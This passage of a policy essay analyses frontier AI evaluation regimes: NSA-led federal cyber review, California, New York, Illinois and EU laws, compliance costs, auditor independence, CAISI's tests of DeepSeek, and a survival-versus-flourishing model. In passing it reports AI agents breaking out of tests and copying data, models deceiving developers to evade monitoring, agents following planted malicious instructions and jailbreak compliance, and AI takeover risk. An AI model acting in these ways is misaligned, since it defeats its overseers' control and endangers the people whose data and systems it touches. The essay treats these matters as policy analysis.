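*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argues that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. In July the sponsors followed the draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add AI containment rules to the bill after the Hugging Face attack. Congress was still considering the bill in October.

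There is therefore little sign that cyber tests displaced other kinds of regulation from Congress's agenda. They had more effect on which part of the government does the testing. The order gave the NSA the decisive role and the Commerce Department a consultative one, although the Commerce Department's centre already had agreements with the main developers and was the obvious body to expand.

### Putting the review in a security agency

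The NSA is well placed to judge hacking ability because it has long experience of breaking into and defending computer systems, and its staff can use secret intelligence about what attackers are doing. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it.

The main drawback of federal review is that outsiders can't check the work. The British institute published how Mythos Preview performed and what was unrealistic about the test, so readers could judge the result. The American benchmark is classified, and agencies share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln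 Laboratory, carry out independent assessments while federal agencies still make the final decision.

Security agencies also want to use these models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling them to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may come to see it as an asset as well as a danger if it is very good at hacking. There is no evidence that this has influenced a review, but outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence because the benchmark is classified.

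Officials also gain power by selecting trusted partners. Early access is an advantage, as it was in Project Glasswing, and the government has published no criteria for granting it. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, warn that this lets officials pick winners and losers. The FRONTIER Act would put oversight under civilian leadership, which would probably make such decisions easier to challenge.

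### Whether voluntary review will harden or fade

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, and Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. The new order comes with no additional funding, and the accord is not legally enforceable. If the companies miss their deadlines and the White House loses interest, both could stop having any effect without anyone formally ending them.

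Voluntary rules can also become binding without a new law. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, points out that commitments like the accord can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A company that skips outside audits might find it harder to defend itself in court after an accident.

According to a Lawfare discussion of the vetting plans, the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require review before release, so a formal licensing system would probably need an act of Congress. But the Commerce Department was able to use existing export control powers when it issued the directive that cut off users' access to Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

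Sacks was therefore partly right that the government would start to control releases, but it used a power that existed before the order and that cancelling the order would not have removed. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise a response to the next alarm under political pressure. The government suspended Fable 5 less than three weeks later, after the order took effect but before agencies had built the review it called for.

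## State and European laws: who bears the cost of evaluation

Federal review of new AI models in the United States is voluntary, so a developer that finds it too expensive can decline it. State and European laws impose duties that developers of the most capable models can't decline. These duties already apply in California and the European Union, and will begin in New York and Illinois in January 2027.

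A common objection to such duties is that they favour established companies, because a thorough test costs roughly the same whoever built the model. If the duties are expensive enough, some small companies will never compete with the large ones.

Legislators anticipated this objection. California's SB 53 is meant to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state laws mostly achieve this. The objection applies more strongly to the European law and to large companies' influence over what counts as good practice.

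### Which companies the laws cover

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any company that trains one must publish basic facts about it on release, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

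| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, or the European Commission designates the model |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
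| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Registration from January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

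The state laws do not require a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue to publish any dangerous-capability results. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and chooses safeguards. With each new frontier model, it must summarise its test results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Officials could learn from these summaries about models that a company never releases, which federal review would mostly miss.

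None of the state laws specifies a test. Each defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer decides which tests would reveal such a risk and what score would be too high, and a company that promises less in its framework has fewer obligations.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which also generally calls for independent outside evaluators.

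Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. A company could pass this audit by running poor tests exactly as its framework described, so the audit does not fill the gap in the state laws. A bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) in May would address this problem more directly by setting minimum standards for frameworks.

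The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. In the other kind, a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could probably have argued that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify.

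### What compliance costs

Public estimates of the cost are scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that developers already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, and no significant new spending for more than a year. It gives no cost figures. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so the second law adds much less work than the first.

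The European Commission estimated in 2021, when it proposed the AI Act, that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk AI system worth €170,000, or about 4% of its value, plus a few thousand euros for verifying compliance. The high-risk category covers products such as software for screening job applicants, so the estimate is no guide to the cost of testing whether a frontier model can help make a virus.

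Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a law costs a large frontier developer $5 million a year in tests, reports, lawyers and auditors. That is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and about 0.008% for one with $65 billion, so the smaller company spends 130 times as large a share of its revenue.

This comparison exaggerates the larger company's advantage, because it probably releases more models. A better formula is:

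*burden = (fixed yearly cost + cost per model × number of models) ÷ revenue*

If the fixed cost is $2 million and testing and documenting each model costs $3 million, the smaller company still pays $5 million for its one model. A larger company with 20 models pays $62 million, or about 0.1% of its revenue. As a share of revenue, the smaller company's burden is now about ten times as heavy, which is still a disadvantage.

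A heavier burden matters for competition mainly if it keeps companies out, and $5 million in compliance costs is unlikely to keep out a company that can afford to train a frontier model. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Compliance would add less than 4% to that cost. The state laws also impose the expensive duties only once a company has $500 million in revenue.

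The European threshold is a tenth as high, so on the same assumptions the training run costs about $14 million. The same $5 million would add more than a third to that, and a start-up would have to pay it before earning anything. The code of practice allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, which should reduce the cost. Even so, the incumbency objection is strongest here. In July 2025 the head of Mistral, a French developer much smaller than OpenAI, joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral nevertheless signed the code soon afterwards, while Meta refused to.

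Safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring of Astra can cost far more than the tests that lead to them. But their cost grows with the amount of computing a company does, so it burdens large and small developers more evenly than a fixed testing cost does.

### Fees and fines

New York and Illinois also charge each large developer a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering their laws, but neither statute says what the shares are based on. If they are based on revenue, the fee favours no developer. If ten companies split a $10 million bill equally, each pays $1 million, an amount that would matter only to the smallest.

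Fines in the state laws favour large companies more clearly. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the company with $500 million and about 0.0015% for the one with $65 billion. The RAISE Act as first signed allowed penalties of $10 million and then $30 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. A company with $65 billion in revenue might reasonably treat the current fines as a minor expense, although it would still care about bad publicity.

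The maximum European fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same company could owe almost $2 billion. For a developer with turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3% of turnover, so the smallest developers face the largest maximum fine relative to their size.

### Companies near the thresholds

Exempting small companies spares them most of the burden, but it creates a new one for companies about to outgrow the exemption. If compliance costs $5 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar of revenue, it needs $25 million of extra revenue to cover the cost of crossing the threshold. It would therefore make more profit on revenue of $499 million than on $510 million.

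Few AI companies are likely to hold back for this reason. A company whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $525 million in less than four weeks. The threshold might deter a slow-growing company, or one for which frontier models are a sideline. Latham & Watkins advises companies approaching the thresholds to start preparing well in advance.

Counting affiliates' revenue has a larger effect, because a start-up with no sales becomes a large frontier developer if a company with more than $500 million in revenue takes control of it. This stops big companies from avoiding the law by training models in small subsidiaries. A start-up that accepts a minority investment from a big company probably stays exempt, as long as the investor does not control it.

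Under the revenue threshold, some developers of dangerous models also face few requirements. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and sell nothing, and it would have to file only the basic reports. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to pass another law. Legislators chose revenue because it shows which companies can afford the testing, though it is a poor measure of who should test on safety grounds.

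Falling computing prices can also change which companies a threshold covers. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $140 million today will cost about $35 million in four years, and smaller companies will be training frontier models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027, so that the heavier duties continue to apply to well-resourced companies, but the department can only recommend changes.

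Companies must also keep track of many separate laws. Slaughter and May count more than 1,800 AI-related bills in 46 state legislatures by July 2026. Most have nothing to do with frontier models, and the main frontier laws are deliberately similar, but companies still have to read them. Large companies already employ people to do this work.

### Developers of open-weight models

The state laws have no general exemption for developers who publish their models' weights. These laws define deployment to include letting others copy and modify a model. The EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk.

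Testing an open-weight model need not cost much more than testing a closed one, although the developer should test more thoroughly for what people could do after removing the model's refusals. A bad result is harder to deal with, because the developer cannot filter how people use their own copies or ban them from using the model. The developer may have to choose between removing the dangerous ability before release, which is hard, and keeping the weights private.

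A law that pushes developers to keep model weights private would help incumbents that sell access to closed models, even if it never mentioned them. The law could still be justified. If an open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic, it should face a stricter standard because it can't be recalled once its weights are released.

The state duties mostly do not apply to people who adapt open models. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a company that adds a little training to a downloaded model should not count. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as responsible for it only if the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training.

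### Who decides what counts as good practice

The state laws require companies to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Established companies have the most say in that consensus. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop such practices, before any of these laws passed. The California and New York legislatures noted that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and then made the practice compulsory.

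This reduces the laws' cost to incumbents, since they mostly have to continue what they were doing. All three states accept an ordinary system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A newer company must build the same system from scratch. It can save some money by copying a competitor's published framework, but the tests may then suit the competitor's models and staff better than its own.

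A bill can also reward developers for publishing documents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, would shield a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Large companies are the most likely to have such agreements already, and protection from a ruinous lawsuit would be worth far more to them than the cost of writing the reports.

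### Which developers supported the laws

Incumbent AI developers have a mixed record on evaluation duties, though one would expect them to support the duties if these mainly protected incumbents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic first asked for amendments, then wrote that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, whereas OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements in place of the state's own rules.

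The push for SB 53 came from three advocacy groups that don't develop frontier models. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors.

OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of New York's law when the governor signed it in December 2025, while asking for a national standard. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were major funders of a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the law in the state assembly. Andreessen Horowitz's opposition fits the idea that such laws burden challengers, since it invests in many AI start-ups, but Brockman's does not fit it well, since OpenAI is already a leading developer.

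OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported two California bills. SB 813 would give independent organisations a role in verifying that AI systems are safe, and AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors. The idea of licensed verifiers has spread beyond California. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for federal licensing and a Virginia law that requires state officials to study the idea.

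A company can support bills like these to burden its rivals, but it could give the same support for other reasons. It may believe the duties reduce a danger it takes seriously. It may want one set of rules instead of fifty, or prefer a mild law now to a harsh one after an accident. An early version of SB 813 also offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits, which a company would want even if it had no competitors.

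A company's position on particular clauses would be better evidence of its motives. A developer that wanted to burden its rivals would try to lower or remove the revenue threshold. One that supported the exemption for small companies and accepted a costly duty for itself would be giving up most of the competitive benefit. By this test, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does not look much like an attempt to burden rivals, because the law exempts smaller ones from the heavier duties. But Anthropic already published most of what the law requires, so the endorsement is also weak evidence of sacrifice.

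### Evaluators with a commercial interest

Laws that require testing or auditing create customers for evaluators, who can therefore gain from them more directly than developers do. The best-known dispute concerned Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. The center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, one version of which would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing. Critics pointed out that he stood to profit from a bill he was promoting, and in July 2024 he gave up his stake in the company.

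Leicht thinks that the episode lost the bill a lot of support before Hendrycks resolved the conflict. That is plausible, but the legislature still passed the bill, and the governor gave other reasons for his veto, mainly that the bill singled out the largest models. Hendrycks' financial interest doesn't show that his arguments were wrong, and he had warned about extreme risks from AI before Gray Swan existed. Because of that interest, though, legislators should have sought advice on the audit clause from somebody who wasn't going to sell audits.

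Illinois's SB 315 addresses part of this problem by forbidding a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and by forbidding payment that depends on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. It is also unclear whether an evaluation company that already earns much of its income from a developer could audit that developer.

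The independence rules leave few possible auditors. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. The firm advises large developers to look for auditors now, more than a year before they need one. CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies, has argued that no credible system of independent auditors exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. CCIA's members would rather avoid audits, but the shortage seems real. If it lasts until 2028, auditors can charge high prices, and a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue will have only 90 days to hire one, in competition with much richer developers.

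New York is trying a different arrangement, with a research centre that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently. The governor launched it at Binghamton University on 10 November 2026, the same day the state opened the portal where large developers must register. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital and will help the state's AI office review companies' frameworks. Since the centre does not depend on developers' fees, it has less reason to please them than a hired auditor would. But the Act does not give it a right to examine unreleased models, so it may still need developers' permission for the most useful tests.

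New York State Senate records also include a bill that would have an outside verifier check whether each large developer follows its own framework. The verifier would work for the developer, as in Illinois.

Enforcement will also depend on the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that a spokeswoman gave no details of how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

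### American tests of Chinese models

Evaluations can also affect competition even when no law requires them, because a government can publish results that influence what people buy. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models generally did better, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks.

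Many of the tests measured security rather than dangerous capability. CAISI reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government positions and compared their prices.

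The security results are useful to buyers, who would want to know whether an agent is easy to hijack, whatever country it came from. But the results are less decisive than they look, because DeepSeek publishes its weights and a careful company can add its own filters, though an individual who downloads the model probably won't.

The Commerce Department also exists to promote American business. When it published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Two months earlier, the administration had told CAISI to examine Chinese models for political bias. This does not mean that CAISI falsified anything, and it published enough about its methods for others to check. But an agency can steer buyers with accurate results by choosing which suppliers to examine and which differences to emphasise.

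The number of buyers that changed supplier is unknown. Several American agencies and states had banned DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, so for them the evaluation supported a decision they had already made. Private companies had more freedom to respond, but many were choosing Chinese open models because these models were cheap and easy to adapt. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen roughly tenfold or more during the year.

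DeepSeek also complicates the claim that testing laws protect American incumbents. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Later Chinese models may be larger, but V3 was good enough to alarm American developers without giving DeepSeek any of the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic now have.

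## Comparing effects on survival with effects on the long-run future

In most of the cases from 2025 and 2026, tests changed what a company or government did, but something similar would often have happened within months anyway. The table gives a rough judgement on each case. "Small" means too small to measure.

| Case | Decision changed | Likely counterfactual | Survival effect | Possible trajectory effect | Strength of evidence |
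|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent | Similar safeguards soon afterwards | Very small at first, perhaps larger with later models | Slight advantage for established laboratories | Moderate, from one laboratory trial |
| Reassuring reports, such as o3's | No clear change | OpenAI releases o3 anyway | Near zero for o3, harmful if a dangerous model passes the same way | Public gets used to claims it can't check | Good on the reports, weak on their effects |
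| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic withheld general release for nine weeks | Ordinary launch | Small gain from repaired software | Faster competition, early access for large firms | Moderate on repairs, weak on publicity |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled the other | Earlier launches with weaker safeguards | Small gain from security and monitoring | Little | Good on the decisions, weak on the risk removed |
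| Break-ins during tests | Developers paused tests and tightened controls | Similar behaviour in training, perhaps noticed later | Uncertain, probably a small gain from better containment | Fewer outside groups able to test | Good on the incidents, weak on the counterfactual |
| US federal review | Government set up voluntary cyber review | Similar order a few months later | Small | Security agency controls testing and helps select who gets early access | Good on the rules, weak on results |
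| State and European laws | Large developers must publish or carry out tests | Leading developers continue much of this voluntarily | Small | Established companies' habits become the legal standard | Good on the rules, weak on costs and results |

Outsiders can check when OpenAI launched Astra, but they can't observe a catastrophe that didn't happen or how a law passed in 2025 will affect people in 2125. The judgements about survival and trajectory are therefore guesses, and the effects may all be tiny. Knowing how to compare them is still useful, because one tiny effect can be a hundred times as large as another.

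### A model of survival and flourishing

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could affect the long-run future, uses a simple model for this. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) approximates the expected value of the future as

*V = S × F*

S, for surviving, is the probability that nothing this century locks in a future of almost no value. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, where 1 is the value of the best feasible future and 0 is the value of extinction. If an AI with worthless goals took permanent control, that would normally count as a failure to survive, even if it left humans alive.

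Suppose that evaluations change S by ΔS and F by ΔF. The new value is

*(S + ΔS) × (F + ΔF) = SF + FΔS + SΔF + ΔSΔF*

The last term multiplies two very small numbers, so it makes almost no difference. Subtracting the original value, SF, leaves

*ΔV ≈ FΔS + SΔF*

and dividing by SF gives the proportional change:

*ΔV ÷ V ≈ ΔS ÷ S + ΔF ÷ F*

If evaluations raise the chance of survival (S) but lower the value of the future given survival (F), they do good overall only if F falls by a smaller proportion than S rises.

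For illustration, let S be 0.8 and F be 0.2. A survival probability of 0.8 is a little pessimistic compared with some published estimates. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites estimates of the risk of extinction this century of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 16%. The value for F is much more speculative. Forethought thinks F is low because even a rich and peaceful society could make a moral mistake that wastes most of what the future could offer, and it uses 0.1 in its own illustration.

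Suppose that evaluations raise S by 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. This adds 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 to the value of the future. A fall in F of only 0.00025, from 0.2 to 0.19975, would cancel this gain, because 0.8 × 0.00025 is also 0.0002. That is a fall of one eighth of one per cent.

This break-even percentage would be the same if F were 0.1 or 0.5, so the dispute over how good the future will be matters less than one might expect. The value of S matters more. If S were only 0.1, the same gain of 0.001 would be worth a 1% loss in F. People who think a catastrophe is very likely therefore have less reason to worry about side effects. They also have less reason because, if humanity does survive, it will probably be due to some upheaval, and a testing law from 2026 might not remain in force afterward.

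### How large the trajectory effect might be

One way to estimate the loss in F is to multiply two guesses:

*proportional loss in F = chance that evaluations decide a lasting outcome × proportional loss if they do*

If evaluations have a 1% chance of deciding a lasting outcome that makes the future 5% worse, the expected loss is 0.05%. This is below the break-even of 0.125%, so the survival gain is larger. With a 5% chance and a 10% loss, the expected loss is 0.5%, four times the break-even. None of these inputs comes from data, and nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance for an event like this.

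Breaking the chance that evaluations decide a lasting outcome into steps doesn't make it much easier to estimate. People must fix a lasting arrangement for controlling AI, testing rules must determine which arrangement it is, and those rules must differ from the ones that would have existed without the evaluations. Probabilities of 33%, 10% and 30% for these steps look defensible and multiply to about 1%, but probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40% also look defensible and multiply to 5%.

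Evaluations could also have good lasting effects. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that mandatory safety testing of AI systems used to develop other AI could slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Institutions would then have more time to react before anyone makes irreversible decisions. Forethought adds that such rules would probably need international agreement, since they would otherwise hold back the countries that follow them.

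Good and bad effects partly cancel in an expected value. Suppose the chance of deciding a lasting outcome is 5%, and the outcome is equally likely to make the future 10% better or 10% worse. The expected change in F is then zero. If the outcome is instead 60% likely to be bad and 40% likely to be good, the expected loss is 5% × (60% − 40%) × 10% = 0.1%, just below the break-even. To show that trajectory effects outweigh survival gains, a critic of evaluations therefore needs reasons to expect the lasting effects to be both large and mostly bad.

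### Survival gains from preventing smaller disasters

A gain of 0.001 in S may be far too high an estimate for some safeguards, because most of the disasters they prevent would not end civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

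The median expert put this chance at 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and kept the weights of frontier models private, and if sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, a large benefit. But if one such epidemic in 10,000 would end civilisation, ten years of these measures would raise S by only 0.0000085, less than a hundredth of the gain in the worked example.

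For the measures to raise S by 0.001 over ten years, about one epidemic in 85 would have to end civilisation. That is hard to believe, because the definition includes any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed millions without coming close to ending civilisation. The measures also include DNA screening, which does not depend on tests of AI models, so evaluations would account for only part of any increase in S.

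*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model based partly on past cases and expert judgement. It considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and a study of attack planning also finds a significant effect. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which would mean roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. Preventing those deaths is a strong reason for safeguards even if S barely changes.

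The link between test results and the risk of an epidemic may also be weaker than it looks. After the 2025 laboratory trial found little uplift, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large outbreak. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected this likelihood only to double if fivefold uplift were found in the future. On those forecasts, a safeguard that removed all of that uplift would at most halve the risk.

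Controls on a developer's own AI agents could matter more for survival. An agent that escapes a test and copies someone's data does far less damage than an epidemic, but a much more capable agent that escaped might permanently take power from people, which would count directly against S. The containment measures that followed the Hugging Face attack could therefore more plausibly produce a gain of 0.001 than filters on questions about anthrax could, though nobody has estimated their effect.

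### Rivals without safeguards

Survival gains also shrink if a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. Suppose keeping the capability from attackers for ten years would raise S by 0.001, but a filter keeps it from them for only six months because an open-weight model then offers the same capability. If the risk is the same each year, the filter achieves only a twentieth of that gain, and the break-even loss in F drops from 0.125% to about 0.006%. Even the smaller trajectory estimate, 0.05%, is about eight times this break-even loss, so it would outweigh the survival gain.

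This calculation understates the value of the developer's filters if each new generation of models brings new dangers, because the filters then protect people for six months each time. It also understates their value if defenders use those months well, as Project Glasswing's partners did to some extent. The experts who expected safeguards to bring the risk of an epidemic almost back to normal assumed that leading models had private weights, so their forecast doesn't show what filters achieve when open models are close behind.

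### What it is worth to prevent a catastrophe

The model also assumes that a world saved from catastrophe would be as good as any other surviving world. Forethought doubts this, because a world that needed a last-minute rescue has probably handled other things badly too.

In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. The average F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, since 38 ÷ (38 + 2) = 0.95. The expected F in a world where a catastrophe was prevented is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

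If the same correction applied to the earlier example, the survival gain would be worth about a fifth as much, and the break-even loss in F would fall to about 0.025%. The smaller trajectory estimate of 0.05% would then outweigh the survival gain. But the full correction is probably too large for evaluations, because a test result prevents a catastrophe only if somebody acts on it, and that is more likely in a well-run world.

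The long-run future after human extinction may also be more valuable than the model implies. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, and that if none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacement civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction would have only about a quarter of the value it would otherwise have. This reduces the long-run benefit of preventing a pandemic that kills only humans. It applies less clearly to AI takeover, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation, and preventing that has long-run value only if the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours.

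### When better safety leads to more risk

People often take more risks when something becomes safer. Economists call this risk compensation, and a classic study by Peltzman in 1975 concluded that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI with a simple model of one company. To avoid confusion with S for survival, let W be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the AI that the company deploys, measured by how much the company gains from it. Let k be how much better the company considers life without the AI than a catastrophe. The company maximises

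*probability of survival × (C + k)*

where

*probability of survival = e^(−C ÷ W)*

A small increase in C raises the second factor by a proportion of 1 ÷ (C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion of 1 ÷ W. The company stops when these are equal, so it chooses C = W − k, or no AI at all if W is less than k. More safety work therefore leads it to deploy a more capable system. If k is zero, the extra capability exactly cancels the benefit of the safety work, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work is done. If k is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once W exceeds k and the company starts deploying AI.

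The result is less gloomy if there is a limit to how much capability the company wants. For example, let k be 1 and the limit be 3:

| Safety work (W) | Capability deployed (C) | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first, safety work makes deployment more attractive, which lowers the chance of survival. Once the company has as much capability as it wants, further safety work raises the chance of survival again. Flying followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But safety work done after flying became common has made each flight much less dangerous.

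The essay concludes that compensation is probably incomplete in most cases, partly because people take time to respond. The strength of compensation depends on how much safety concerns are holding companies back. A commenter doubted that they were holding anyone back much, in which case little would offset safety work. The essay agrees about current systems but predicts that compensation will become stronger when AI offers enormous benefits along with large risks.

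AI companies showed a little more restraint in 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview until it could block dangerous requests, and OpenAI paused some work on Astra, improved its controls and then launched it. Those safeguards made the models safer, but they also made the companies willing to release them. If this willingness to release cancelled half of a survival gain, the break-even loss in F would halve to about 0.06%. If it cancelled more than the whole gain, the safeguards would have done harm even without any trajectory effect.

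Evaluations differ from other safety work because they can show that a model is more dangerous than people thought. An alarming result should make a company deploy less. Tests can also bring developers' views of the risk closer together, which helps because the developer most likely to go ahead is the one that most underestimates the danger. But a poor test can be worse than no test, because a falsely reassuring result encourages the company to deploy the model without making it any less dangerous.

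### An estimate from 2023

In early 2023, before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside researcher wrote a story in which evaluations prevent an existential catastrophe in 2027. The researcher then listed six ways the story could fail and guessed the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps had worked.

| Way to fail | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers can't develop useful tests | 25% |
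| Companies don't adopt them | 10% |
| Companies adopt less demanding tests instead | 10% |
| Developers find ways to pass the tests without fixing the problem | 18% |
| Work on evaluations speeds up AI capabilities | 2% |
| Alarming results don't make companies more cautious | 20% |

The chance of avoiding all six is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 39%. The researcher called the credences wild guesses. Success meant preventing at least one catastrophe, not every later one. The decisive test in the story also detects deception, so it is closer to an alignment evaluation than a dangerous-capability evaluation.

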